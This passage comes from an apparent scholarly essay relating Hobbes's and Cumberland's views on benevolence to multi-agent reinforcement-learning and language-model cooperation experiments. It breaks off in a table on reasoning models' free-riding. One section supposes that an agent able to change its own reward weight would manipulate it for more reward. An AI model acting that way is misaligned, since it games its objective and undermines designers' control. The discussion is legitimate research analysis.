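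(α*S*^ρ + (1 − α)*O*^ρ)^(1/ρ).

Here α is the weight on the agent's own return, so a lower α means more altruism. When ρ is 1, the formula is a plain weighted sum. As ρ falls, the formula gives lower values to unequal outcomes. With equal weights and a ρ of 1/2, for example, it gives 2.25 for returns of 4 and 1, but 2.5 for returns of 2.5 each.

In the main *Clean Up* experiment, pairs of altruistic and fair agents had an α of 0.3, so each agent valued the other's return more than twice as much as its own when the returns were equal. Attempts to clean failed half the time. Both agents in these pairs cleaned regularly in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for inequity-averse pairs. Selfish pairs and pairs that maximised their average reward (a *w* of 1) always ended up with one agent cleaning and the other eating. Per episode, the altruistic and fair pairs earned about 310, the pairs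 maximising the average 180, the inequity-averse pairs 140 and the selfish pairs 120.

Changing one weight at a time, Wei and colleagues found that in *Clean Up*, altruism (α) mainly affected how much cleaning the pair did, while fairness (ρ) affected who did it. Lowering ρ from 1 to −0.2 made rewards and labour more equal without significantly changing the total amount of cleaning. Lowering α from 0.9 towards 0.1 increased cleaning, but when α was extremely small, equality of both rewards and labour collapsed. When ρ is 1, an α of 0.1 corresponds to a *w* of 9, well into the range where Taylor's pure altruists start to interfere with each other.

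In *Harvest*, altruism kept pairs of agents from overeating, but a dislike of inequality had little effect in groups of five except at an extreme setting. The agents already earned similar amounts while destroying the stock, so disliking inequality gave them no reason to eat less.

All these agents could fire the penalty beam. They fired it often at the start of training, when they acted at random, but quickly learned not to, so punishment doesn't explain the cooperation. The main weakness is scale, since most of the experiments used two agents, and the *Harvest* comparison between methods used a single random seed.

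### Caring about outcomes one can't see

Many of these agents are given each other's rewards, information that people never get about one another. Mohamed and colleagues removed it, so each of their agents sees what happens to the others but only its own reward. The agent learns to predict its reward from its own experience, then uses what it learned to estimate what it would have earned in the others' place.

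The agent can add these estimates to its reward through one of the three formulas. Or it can keep a selfish reward and use the estimates when it updates its policy, so that actions become more likely if the others then do better than expected. The incentive test is hard to apply to the second method because we can't check the benevolent habits the agent acquires against a benevolent goal. As Mohamed and colleagues point out, the agent is no longer maximising any fixed social objective.

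The researchers chose settings using a few trial runs, then trained each chosen design from scratch in eight new runs. The table gives average extrinsic rewards per episode, for groups of five in *Clean Up* and seven in *Harvest*. "Told" means that agents saw the others' true rewards. In the estimated rows, the first two terms are applied in the policy update and inequity aversion is applied in the reward.

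| Social term | Others' outcomes | *Clean Up*, group | *Clean Up*, poorest agent | *Harvest*, group | *Harvest*, poorest agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Others' average | told | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Others' average | estimated | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Fixed ratio | told | 1,405 | 5 | 744 | 3 |
| Fixed ratio | estimated | 1,205 | 84 | 213 | 24 |
| Inequity aversion | told | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
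| Inequity aversion | estimated | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

In *Clean Up*, agents that had to estimate other agents' rewards did about as well as agents that were told them. In *Harvest*, agents that had to estimate did much worse than agents that were told. The observations in *Harvest* are more complicated, and the beam's large penalty dominates what the agents learn to predict, so they are worse at recognising the small reward from an apple.

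The most productive benevolent groups left at least one agent with almost no apples. Among the *Clean Up* agents that were told the others' average, the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest ate no apples in the final stage of training. In *Harvest*, one agent ate about 560 of the group's 657 apples while the other six held back. These outcomes are consistent with the agents' reward, because a term that adds up or averages apples does not depend on who eats them. The group can therefore settle on any division of labour that produces a lot.

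The agent that cleans all day is a hard case for Cumberland's claim about happiness. It may be well off by its own values, since it values the apples the others eat, but an outsider would judge that it worked the whole episode for nothing. Wei and colleagues' results suggest that adding fairness to benevolence would help, and in *Clean Up* the inequity-averse agents that made estimates shared the work. Their two poorest did 51% of the cleaning, compared with 40% under an equal split.

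Mohamed and colleagues suspect that knowing the true rewards hindered inequity aversion. Judged only by earnings so far, an eater is far ahead of a cleaner, even though the cleaner can expect apples soon. With a strong penalty for being ahead, agents that were told the true rewards stopped eating altogether, so their designers had to choose a weak penalty. The estimating agents also counted what each of the others could expect to earn next, which made the cleaner look less badly off. But in this comparison only the estimating agents looked ahead, and they harvested about half as much when they didn't, so their advantage probably comes from looking ahead rather than from having to estimate the rewards.

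It disappeared when agents could see only the part of the map around them. The look-ahead then gave inaccurate estimates for positions the agents had never been in, and the inequity-averse agents in *Clean Up* harvested nothing unless they also had a memory. Agents that valued the others' average through the policy update still collected about 1,280 apples.

In *Harvest*, where the beam was available, the inequity-averse agents with true rewards used it on each other. Each hit lowers the combined reward of the two agents involved by 51, so a total of −1,935 implies at least 38 hits per episode on average, though the runs varied enormously. Hughes and colleagues had found that envy could enforce cooperation in the same kind of game, but here it led to a feud. With nine agents, even groups whose members valued the others' average reward ended with large negative totals, which only the beam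 can produce. An agent that cares about others has no obvious reason to take 50 from one of them, so this looks more like a failure of learning than of motive.

A control in *Harvest* shows that an even division is not by itself evidence that agents care about each other. The control agents had a social term that only rescaled their own reward and ignored everyone else. They collected 302 apples and left their poorest member with 31, more than any of the groups in the table.

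### Taking turns at the lever

In *Escape Room*, cooperating requires little benevolence if two other agents are already pulling the lever. A third agent can then give up 1 unit of reward to bring two agents 10 each, so a *w* above 1/20 is enough. If fewer than two others are pulling, its effort is wasted, so benevolent agents face something like a stag hunt.

The group reached the full 17 when agents were told the others' average, and averaged 15.7 when agents estimated it and used the estimate in the policy update. When the estimate went into the reward instead, the group stayed at 0 because its members had never gone through the open door and so had never learned that doing so was good for anyone. This is the same problem as trying to help someone while misunderstanding what benefits them, except that these agents did not know there was a benefit.

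In the groups that escaped, the same three agents always took the loss. Mohamed and colleagues then gave each agent a record of how everyone had done in earlier episodes, and reduced its reward for gains when it had been ahead. Because no one else imposes this reduction, it is part of the agent's motives rather than an external sanction. The agents began to share the loss, but the group missed out on about a quarter of its possible earnings because they had no way to agree on whose turn it was. With five agents, each pulled at the first step with a probability of 0.35, and exactly three did so only 18% of the time, as expected if they chose independently.

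Averaging worked less well in larger groups. As the number of agents grows, each one has less influence on the policy update, and groups of twelve trained with this method no longer opened the door at all.

### When reputation is already in place

If a built-in motive is not enough, it might still help an external sanction work. In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021), ten Q-learning agents played the donation game with random partners. A central rule gave each agent a good or bad reputation. Agents earned a good reputation by cooperating with partners who had one and defecting against those with a bad reputation.

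Evolutionary models predict around 70% cooperation under this rule when the recipient gains five times what the helper gives up. The Q-learners did hardly any better than they did under a useless rule. Even when the recipient gained ten times what the helper gave up, cooperation reached only about 40%. Defecting against everyone is still an equilibrium, and early in training, when agents behave erratically, a good reputation brings no reliable reward. Hume expected people to keep their promises for fear of losing others' trust, but these agents mostly learned to ignore the system for withdrawing it.

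Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. They added some agents with fixed strategies that steered the rest towards the good equilibrium, and they gave learners an intrinsic reward based on how well their own strategy would do against itself. Together, these stabilised cooperation, even when agents also had to learn how to assign reputations.

The intrinsic reward is closer to the Kantian motive of *homo moralis* than to benevolence. In the donation game with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a cooperator playing against itself would earn 2 and a defector 0. If the agent adds *k* times that amount to its reward, it cooperates unconditionally when *k* is above 1/2, without considering the effect on its partner. Agents also still have reputations, so partners can penalise a defector by refusing to cooperate. The motive helps learners find an equilibrium that this external sanction supports.

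### Selfish newcomers and fixed weights

A designer can make an agent pass the incentive test by giving others' welfare enough weight in its reward. The experiments show that agents with such rewards can often learn to cooperate in complicated games, but sometimes fail to do so even when their rewards favour cooperation.

The experiments provide much less evidence about invasion. Wei and colleagues gave all the agents in a group the same preferences, and Mohamed and colleagues did the same in their main comparisons. Hughes and colleagues came closest to testing invasion. They found that guilt works only when nearly all the agents have it, and they describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable".

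The rewards in Mohamed and colleagues' table suggest that selfish agents could exploit the benevolent groups. In *Clean Up*, the richest agent ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing, while the poorest cleaned but ate none. A selfish newcomer could also eat without cleaning, and the cleaners would keep working because its apples would add to their reward just as anyone else's do. If agents that earned more extrinsic reward then replaced those that earned less, the cleaners, on whom everyone depends, would be replaced first. In *Harvest*, a single envious agent can hold selfish agents in check, but only by using the beam.

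Retention is untested because the weights in the agents' rewards stay where the designer put them while the agents learn what to do. Mohamed and colleagues compared 108 settings for five agents in *Clean Up*, and in *Escape Room* only 3 of the 16 estimating designs for five agents came close to the best possible result. They kept the settings that did best for the group. An agent that could adjust its own weight to collect more apples would be choosing for itself rather than for the group, and the *Clean Up* agent that ended with no apples would have the most to gain from lowering its weight on benevolence.

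## Reinforcement learning experiments in which benevolence must be learned and kept

Some researchers have removed an added reward once agents had learned to cooperate. Others have let the agents' concern for each other change during training.

### Motives and habits

A learning agent can be benevolent in its reward or only in its policy. Suppose Anna's reward includes Ben's payoff and she has learned to help him. If a designer removes Ben's payoff from her reward, her policy stays the same at first, so she helps him as often as before. But her helping is now only a habit, which further learning can change.

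The donation game shows how long the habit lasts. Let Anna cooperate with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), where θ is a number that learning moves up or down. Cooperating costs her *c* and brings Ben *b*, which she counts as *wb*, so it changes her reward by *wb* − *c* whatever Ben does. Her expected reward is therefore *p*(*wb* − *c*) plus an amount that doesn't depend on her choice. If she learns by following the slope of her expected reward, θ changes in each round by an average of

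η(*wb* − *c*)*p*(1 − *p*),

where η is the learning rate. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when she is undecided and close to zero when she nearly always makes the same choice, because she then rarely tries the other one.

When the benefit *b* is 3, the cost *c* is 1 and *w* is 0.5, *wb* − *c* is 0.5. If the designer then sets *w* to 0, *wb* − *c* becomes −1. Anna unlearns cooperation in half the time she took to learn it, because θ moves back through the same values twice as fast. With a learning rate of 0.01, the times are roughly as follows.

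| *w* | *wb* − *c* | What happens to Anna's cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | rises from 10% to 90% in 5,300 rounds |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | rises from 10% to 90% in 13,300 rounds |
| 1/3 | 0 | stays where it is |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | falls from 90% to 10% in 26,600 rounds |
| 0 | −1 | falls from 90% to 10% in 2,700 rounds |

If Anna cooperates 99% of the time when *w* drops to 0, she still cooperates 98% of the time 5,000 rounds later. An experimenter who stopped there might mistake her strong habit of cooperating for lasting benevolence. Her cooperation rate takes about 9,500 rounds to fall to 90%, but only another 2,700 to fall to 10%.

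### Taking the reward away

*Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor, 2018) reports a similar experiment. Two learners with the same kind of policy as Anna's played a prisoner's dilemma, a game of Chicken or a stag hunt. A third agent, the planner, watched their choices and could give each of them a reward or penalty of up to 3. It learned which rewards and penalties to give by working out how they would change the players' next learning step. The players learned to cooperate in all three games, which they failed to do without the planner.

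After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and let the players continue for another 4,000. Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt. In this version of the game, a selfish player does better by cooperating whenever her partner cooperates more than half the time, so cooperation no longer needs the planner's payments once it is common. In the other two games, one or both players went back to defecting. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) explains in a later account of the experiment that mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in those games without the payments.

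The planner is an external enforcer, so switching it off isn't quite the same as removing a benevolent motive. But these players learn from their total reward regardless of its source, so if the extra reward had come from a term inside them, deleting that term would have had the same effect on their learning.

The planner also handed out less in rewards and penalties as training went on. At first it rewarded cooperation. Once the players mostly cooperated, punishing defection took less intervention than rewarding cooperation, and since defection was by then rare, the total fell towards zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players still needed the planner at that point, though an observer who saw them cooperating with hardly any rewards or penalties might have thought otherwise.

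Where a good equilibrium already exists, a temporary motive to cooperate may be enough. In *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (2026), agents that manage appliances' energy use tended to settle on the worse equilibrium when they learned only from their own costs. An intrinsic bonus for cooperating led them to the best one more often. If the stag hunt is a guide, they should stay there after the bonus is removed.

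Whether cooperation lasts also depends on how much players give up to cooperate. In *Emergence and resilience of cooperation in the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma* (2007), rewarding cooperators spread cooperation among players arranged in space. After the reward ended, cooperation did not decline if players gave up little by cooperating, fell from nearly 100% to about 60% if they gave up a moderate amount, and disappeared if they gave up a lot.

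Cooperative habits can also break down when the rules stay the same but the group grows. Willis and colleagues first trained selfish agents alone in *Commons Harvest*, then added others one at a time. In all five training runs, groups of up to four agents continued to leave enough apples for more to grow. Groups of five to seven stripped the patches. An agent that eats an apple gets the whole apple but bears only its own share of the slower regrowth, and that share shrinks as the group grows.

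*Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) started some agents with a bias towards always cooperating, without rewarding them for it. Other agents learned to exploit them, and cooperation collapsed unless agents had plenty of chances to drop their partners. With those chances, cooperation dipped after about 100,000 episodes and then recovered. Agents with a bias towards tit for tat, which means copying the partner's last move, kept cooperating throughout if they could change partners freely. Agents with no bias never learned to cooperate, even when they could leave their partners.

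If unlearning cooperation requires an agent to try defecting, agents that explore less should stay cooperative longer. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports results that fit this prediction. Agents sharing one policy stayed cooperative at low levels of exploration even when the payoffs favoured defection. With more exploration, cooperation fell quickly as the payoffs became harsher.

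A fixed motive doesn't guarantee lasting cooperation. In Wei and colleagues' *Harvest* experiment, the total reward of inequity-averse groups rose quickly, peaked and then fell well below the peak, although their motives never changed. Selfish groups followed the same path, so the early restraint may have occurred because agents weren't yet good at finding apples. The altruistic and fair groups improved slowly throughout and ended near the other groups' peak. This comparison rests on one training run per method, but it is a reason not to judge a motive by how agents behave early in training.

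### Motives that evolve

Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, used simulated evolution to select the agents' motives. A population of 50 agents played *Clean Up* or *Harvest* in groups of five. Each agent's intrinsic reward came from a very small neural network, which took as input running scores of how well each of the five players had done recently. The network's weights determined whether the agent liked, disliked or ignored the others' success.

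The agents learned their policies from both extrinsic and intrinsic reward. Over a longer period, the program replaced the settings of low-scoring agents with those of high-scoring agents and made small random changes to the reward networks. The scores counted only extrinsic reward, so intrinsic reward for seeing others eat did not raise them. Caring about others could therefore spread only if it led to more apples for the agent or agents the program was scoring.

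Wang and colleagues varied who had which network and who played with whom.

| Reward network | Groups | *Clean Up* | *Harvest* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | random | about 0 | about 400 |
| None | by cooperativeness | no better | no better |
| One per agent | random | no better | moderately better |
| One per agent | by cooperativeness | very high | very high |
| One per group, scored on the group's total | random | very high | very high |

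When each agent had its own network and met others at random, the networks tended to evolve to be selfish. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) cites earlier work by Hughes and colleagues to help explain why. In the game *Clean Up*, they trained some agents that couldn't clean the river and others that received a small reward for the group's success, then mixed the two kinds. Five cleaners did better than five agents that never cleaned. But in a group that already had four cleaners, the fifth agent earned more if it didn't clean, so agents that don't clean can invade a group of cleaners.

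Cooperation did emerge when a matchmaker put similar agents together. In *Clean Up*, it ranked agents by how many steps they had spent cleaning in their last episode and matched cleaners with each other. Matching made no difference to agents without a reward network, so cooperation needed both assortment and a motive that could evolve. The matchmaker could read an exact record of behavior, whereas Frank's honest people had to judge others by their faces. Its measure was cruder in *Harvest*, where it treated any agent that earned less than its group's average as cooperative, even if the agent was just bad at finding apples.

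The other successful method did not require matchmaking. The program gave all five players in a game the same reward network but different policies. It scored each policy on that agent's own return and the network on the group's total. Because everyone in a game shared a network, an agent with a selfish network could never exploit one with a benevolent network. In terms of Hamilton's rule, the players were clones in their motives, though not in their skills, and selection among clones favours valuing others as much as oneself. These groups did about as well as the inequity-averse agents designed by Hughes and colleagues.

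Benevolence arose only when an outside process matched cooperators with each other or judged motives by the success of the group. The shared network was never tested against invasion by selfish agents, because no agent could bring its own motives into the group. Wang and colleagues compare the network to a cultural norm, which can spread because groups that hold it do well. A real group with such a norm would still have to deal with members who didn't share it.

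The networks that evolved under group scoring differed between the games. In *Clean Up*, the network was simple, and Wang and colleagues interpret it as rewarding an agent when other agents are rewarded, which is close to plain benevolence. In *Harvest*, the network's two final weights were large and had opposite signs. Wang and colleagues suggest that agents in this game needed a more complex motive to stop each other from overeating, so this network is less clearly a form of benevolence.

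### Caring about those who are alike

Evolving rewards in this way is slow, because each change in motive can be judged only after a long period of learning. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020) proposes a shortcut in which the designer writes evolutionary fitness into the reward, so that agents can become fitter through learning alone.

Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, take a similar approach. They give each agent a string of made-up genes. An agent's reward is its own payoff plus *h* times the other agent's payoff, where *h* is the share of genes they have in common. An agent's *w* is therefore 1 towards an exact copy of itself and 0 towards an agent with which it shares no genes.

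In their first experiment, 64 agents, one for every possible string of six two-valued genes, played prisoner's dilemmas with each other. The agents could recognise each opponent but not see its genes. They learned to cooperate with those for whom *h* exceeded *c*/*b*, and without the added term they all defected. Under this rule, with a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, each agent helps the 42 genotypes, including its own, that share at least three of its genes, and defects against the 7 that share at most one. It is indifferent between helping and defecting against the 15 that share exactly two.

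Rosseau and colleagues note that this matches Hamilton's rule. But they set *w* equal to *h*, so the rule follows from the ordinary threshold for *w*. The experiment mainly confirms that independent learners can find that threshold by trial and error. No agent reproduces or dies, so the experiment doesn't test whether caring about one's own kind would evolve or last.

In the second experiment, agents couldn't recognise anyone and had to treat all their neighbours alike. There were eight communities of eight agents. Members of a community all had the same three genes, and on average they shared 3/7 of them with agents in other communities. If links between communities are as likely as links within them, an agent's average similarity to its neighbours is about 0.49, so it gains by cooperating when *b* is more than about twice *c*. If links between communities are a tenth as likely, the average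 is about 0.75, and a *b* of 1.34 times *c* is enough. Rosseau and colleagues did find more cooperation when communities were more separate. They also found some cooperation among agents with selfish rewards, which the payoffs don't explain. Perhaps some agents stopped exploring before they had learned which action earned more reward.

Agents that can recognise each other treat their own group well and strangers badly. Rosseau and colleagues predict that this will get worse when groups compete for food, though they have not yet tested it. Suppose group A shares 60% of its genes with both B and C, which share only 20% with each other. If food is so scarce that agents help only those with whom they share more than half their genes, B and C will probably fight, while A stays on good terms with both. An agent in A that values each surviving group, including its own, by its similarity to A gets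 2.2 if all three survive, 1.6 if it helps B wipe out C, and 1 if B and C destroy each other. It would prefer to make peace between them, but if it can't, its concern for both gives it a reason to help one destroy the other so that at least one survives. Benevolence that depends on similarity could therefore cause wars, which Cumberland wanted benevolence to prevent.

### Learning to pay others

Selfish agents can also get help by paying for it. In the donation game, Anna could pay Ben 1.5 whenever he cooperates. He then gains 0.5 by helping her, and she keeps 1.5 of the 3 that his help brings, so both benefit even if neither cares about the other.

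*Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) introduced agents that learn to make such payments on their own. Each agent has an ordinary policy and a separate function that sets how much to pay the others for their actions. After the others have learned from the payments and played again, the agent adjusts its payments to increase its own extrinsic reward, minus a charge for what it paid. Agents that treated paying as just another action performed much less reliably, because a payment changes the other agent's behaviour only in later episodes, while the payer learns only from rewards in the current one.

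Two reward-giving agents learned to cooperate with each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When one of them faced an ordinary learner, it rewarded its partner for cooperating but defected itself. In *Escape Room* with two or three players, groups of reward-giving agents came close to the highest possible total reward. In a two-player *Clean Up*, one agent cleaned while the other gathered almost all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. That cleaner did better than Mohamed and colleagues' benevolent cleaners, which cleaned the whole time and ate no apples.

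The payments are external sanctions, and the help depends on the payer continuing to make them correctly. Around episode 30,000, one of Yang and colleagues' cleaners temporarily stopped cleaning, which they attribute to payments for the wrong actions. After 40,000 episodes, the payer rewarded even a test agent that aimed at the waste and missed, probably because its real partner had cleaned so reliably that the payer no longer needed to distinguish hits from misses. Yang and colleagues leave open how to stop an agent from using payments to exploit others.

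A group can make such payments by rule. In *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022), selfish learners choose roles, some of which the group needs but which pay badly. A table sets how much a member in each role must pay or fine a member in every other role, and everyone must apply it. The program changes the table at random and keeps a change if the group's average payoff rises, with a small penalty for complicated tables. The surviving tables mostly made members in well-paid roles subsidise the others, and groups with these tables earned more than groups of selfish or altruistic individuals without such rules.

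Wang and colleagues and Yaman and colleagues both select for the success of the group. Selection produced a benevolent motive in Wang and colleagues' experiment, where only motives could change, and a system of sanctions in Yaman and colleagues', where only sanctions could change. Neither experiment allowed both to change, so Wang and colleagues' result doesn't show that groups would develop benevolence if they could develop enforcement instead.

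More recent work often keeps the agent selfish and looks for a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) examines how an agent that learns only from its own reward can sustain cooperation, avoid exploitation and win over a partner who would otherwise defect. An agent that does all three through reciprocity gives its partner a reason to cooperate, as Telser's traders do, but neither needs to be benevolent.

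### Whether the designer is the sovereign

A defender of Hobbes could object that the benevolent agents are also under enforcement, because a designer who adds Ben's payoff to Anna's reward seems to be imposing an external sanction. If the designer removes that term, Anna drifts back to defecting, as Baumann and colleagues' players did when the planner stopped rewarding them. Willis and colleagues (2023) similarly complain that intrinsic rewards often come with no account of "where the additional rewards come from". Wang and colleagues did not write the motive into their agents, but they chose a selection process that favoured it.

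The usual reply is that every motive comes from somewhere. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) observes that engineers supply an AI system's rewards, while theories that ground an animal's goals in its bodily needs rely on evolution to explain the origin of those needs. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) describes a similar view from 2010, in which evolution supplies a motivation that serves survival. If an outside origin made a motive a sanction, even a mother's love for her child would count as enforced by natural selection, and Hobbes would be right by definition that nobody can cooperate without enforcement. But he was comparing people who have a sovereign with people who don't, and both have whatever motives nature gave them.

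This reply seems right about where motives come from, but a designer can leave after writing a motive only if the agent can tell for itself how others are faring. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a reward as intrinsic only if the agent can compute it from what it observes in its own lifetime, without access to hidden facts about the environment. Mohamed and colleagues' agents come close to this when they estimate the others' rewards. Wang and colleagues' agents don't, because the simulator gives them the exact rewards everyone has earned, information the researchers acknowledge is rarely available in real systems.

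Cumberland's God is like the planner in Baumann and colleagues' experiment when he judges people after death. But he also made people enjoy helping and suffer from a bad conscience, so he is also like a designer who builds in a motive and then leaves. A believer who stops expecting judgment is like the players after the planner is switched off. If she keeps returning lost purses for years, even when she gives up a lot by doing so, the motive was probably her own. If she slowly stops, she had been returning them because she expected to be judged.

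The same experiment is harder to interpret with a designed agent. Whether the agent's concern for others is seen as external enforcement or as part of its character, both views predict that cooperation will decay when that concern is deleted, so the result can't distinguish between them. A better experiment would leave the concern in place, remove everyone who watches or rewards the agent, and let it change its own *w*.

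Suppose Anna has a *w* of 0.5 and Ben always cooperates. If she sets *w* to 0, she will defect, which raises her own payoff by 1 and lowers Ben's by 3 in each round. By her present values that is a net loss of 0.5, so if she cares about him she will leave *w* alone. If she treats the extra term only as a source of reward, she will compare the total reward she would receive under each setting, which is 3 if she keeps *w* at 0.5 and cooperates, 3 if she sets it to 0 and defects, and 22 if she raises it to 10 and cooperates. She will therefore raise it, and she might look more benevolent than before. But if Ben fell ill and his payoffs turned negative, she would set *w* to 0 to avoid sharing his losses, whereas someone who cared about him would not.

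An observer would also need to know that Anna cares about Ben and doesn't simply like helping. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) shows that an observer who watches an agent in a single group generally can't tell what it wants for itself, even if the observer knows how altruistic it is. An observer who watches every agent in at least two sufficiently different groups can separate each agent's own preferences from its concern for others. For instance, an agent that keeps cleaning the river when its companions have no use for apples probably likes cleaning. The proof assumes that agents know each other's rewards and care about everyone equally, so it doesn't cover agents that favour their own kind, like those of Rosseau and colleagues.

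In the experiments described here, only researchers or simulated evolution could change an agent's motives. If the simple learners could control the extra reward term, they would probably treat it as just another source of reward, because they learn to do whatever increases their total. Hobbes's defender is partly right about these agents, which behave benevolently as long as they can't change the setting that makes them do so.

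## Experiments with language-model agents

A language model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, and its developers usually then train it further on people's judgments about which answers are better. By the time a researcher has it play the donation game, it can probably explain the prisoner's dilemma and has learned to be polite and helpful. Mohamed and colleagues' agents, by contrast, learned about *Clean Up* only by playing it.

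A language model doesn't usually learn during the test. The researcher sends it a prompt describing the rules and what has happened so far, and it replies with a choice. It can respond to a betrayal that the prompt mentions, but the model itself stays the same. The points a Q-learner earns change its estimates and so its later choices, whereas the points a language model earns only appear as a number in its next prompt. Any tendency it has to pursue points comes from its earlier training and the prompt's instructions, so researchers have to infer from its choices how much weight it gives to anyone's payoff, including its own.

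### A commonwealth of nine agents

In *Artificial Leviathan*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2024) used language models to act out Hobbes's argument. Nine GPT-3.5 agents each started with 2 units of food and 10 of land, and ate 1 unit of food a day. Once a day, each could farm, trade, donate or rob another agent.

An agent facing a robber can resist or concede. If it resists, the stronger of the two is more likely to win. If it concedes, the robber becomes its permanent superior and should protect it against other robbers. Any subordinates of the conceding agent also come under the robber. The researchers call the result a commonwealth once every other agent has conceded, directly or through a chain, to a single sovereign.

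All four runs with the standard settings ended in a commonwealth. Across 85 runs with various settings, the agents' actions changed as follows.

| Share of all actions | Before the commonwealth | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robbery | 39.1% | 3.7% |
| Robbery that the target resisted | 31.2% | 1.0% |
| Farming | 47.7% | 73.7% |
| Offers to trade | 13.2% | 22.8% |
| Offers that the other agent accepted | 4.4% | 6.8% |

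The result resembles Hobbes's story partly because the researchers wrote much of that story into the prompts. They told each agent that it was self-centred and unrestrained by ethical considerations, that it should rob if it ran short of food, and that it should concede only after losing to the same robber many times. They also listed the agents it could rob, which were its superiors and agents outside the commonwealth. Once everyone has conceded to one sovereign, nobody is outside, so the rules alone could explain much of the fall in robbery. The rules also partly explain the fall in resistance, because subordinates can't refuse a superior who robs them.

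The agents offered to trade more often under a sovereign, but they accepted only about 30% of offers, compared with 33% before. So there is little sign that they came to trust each other.

The prompts also gave each agent numbers for traits such as aggressiveness and covetousness, but these had almost no effect on what the agents did, so they weren't working as motives. Technical settings mattered more. When Dai and colleagues restricted the model to its most likely replies, the agents did nothing but rob and resist. Agents that remembered only the previous day took more than 90 days on average to reach a commonwealth, and sometimes never did. This last result may fit Hobbes's account, since people who forget their defeats have no reason to submit.

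No agent donated anything in any run, but the researchers had instructed the agents to be selfish, so this isn't evidence against benevolence. They describe their result as "structurally Hobbesian" and don't claim that the agents have Hobbesian minds. The experiment also doesn't test Cumberland's side of the dispute, which would require running the same world with agents that care about each other and can't submit to a sovereign.

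### Fishing without a sovereign

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, came closer to such a test with a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone caught and talk about it. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. A run lasts at most twelve months, and the agents have no way to fine or expel anyone. The researchers worded the instructions to avoid suggesting either greed or cooperation.

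If every agent catches 10 tons a month, the lake always recovers and each agent gets 120 tons over the year. An agent that took everything it could in the first month, while the others caught 10 each, would get 60 tons and then nothing. A selfish agent that thought ahead and trusted the others would therefore hold back until near the end. So restraint in this game depends on foresight and trust as well as benevolence.

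The researchers also wrote versions about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, with the same arithmetic, and ran each version five times per model. GPT-4o preserved the resource for the full year in 8 of its 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7 and GPT-4-turbo in 6. Most of the smaller models destroyed the resource in the first month in nearly every run, which makes no sense even for a selfish agent. Piatti and colleagues conclude that these models mostly failed to work out the long-term effects of their actions.

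Letting agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21%, and most of the talk was negotiation. Agents also sustained the resource for significantly longer when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, which resembles the Kantian reasoning of *homo moralis*. But the prompt, quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also states the largest catch the lake can sustain, so it may have helped by sparing agents that calculation.

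The researchers then ran a version of the invasion test. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a routine before they were joined by a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The resource lasted the year in 5 of 15 runs instead of 8, and the average catch per agent fell from 66 tons to 35. Catches also became much less equal, which suggests the newcomer took more than its share.

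In one of the successful runs, the newcomer fished heavily in its first month, and the others then persuaded it to catch less. It had been instructed to ignore the others' welfare, so it presumably agreed because it too would gain more if the lake's fish survived. The others could not have appealed to its self-interest in this way in the donation game.

These models are now old, and later work has often added external supports. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites follow-up studies that give the agents sanctions, reputations or elected leaders. Such studies may well find better ways to save the fish, but they can't show whether the agents' motives alone would have been enough.

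### Reasoning and free-riding

If failures in GovSim come from poor foresight, models that reason better should cooperate more. In a public goods game, though, good reasoning also shows that contributing lowers the contributor's own payoff.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gürerk's experiment, in which students chose between a community with sanctions and one without. In its version, seven copies of a model play 15 rounds. Each round, every agent picks a community and decides how many of its 20 tokens to put into that community's project, which multiplies them by 1.6 and shares them equally among the members. In the community with sanctions, an agent can pay 1 token to take 3 from another member or to give another member 1. If all seven agents share a project, each token contributed returns 0.23 to the contributor and a total of 1.37 to the others.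 An agent that can't expect sanctions should therefore contribute only if its *w* is above 0.56.

The researchers compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctions | Contributed 5 or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | ordinary | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ordinary | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0% |
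| DeepSeek-V3 | ordinary | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | ordinary | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | reasoning | 12.6 | 70.5% | 29.5% |
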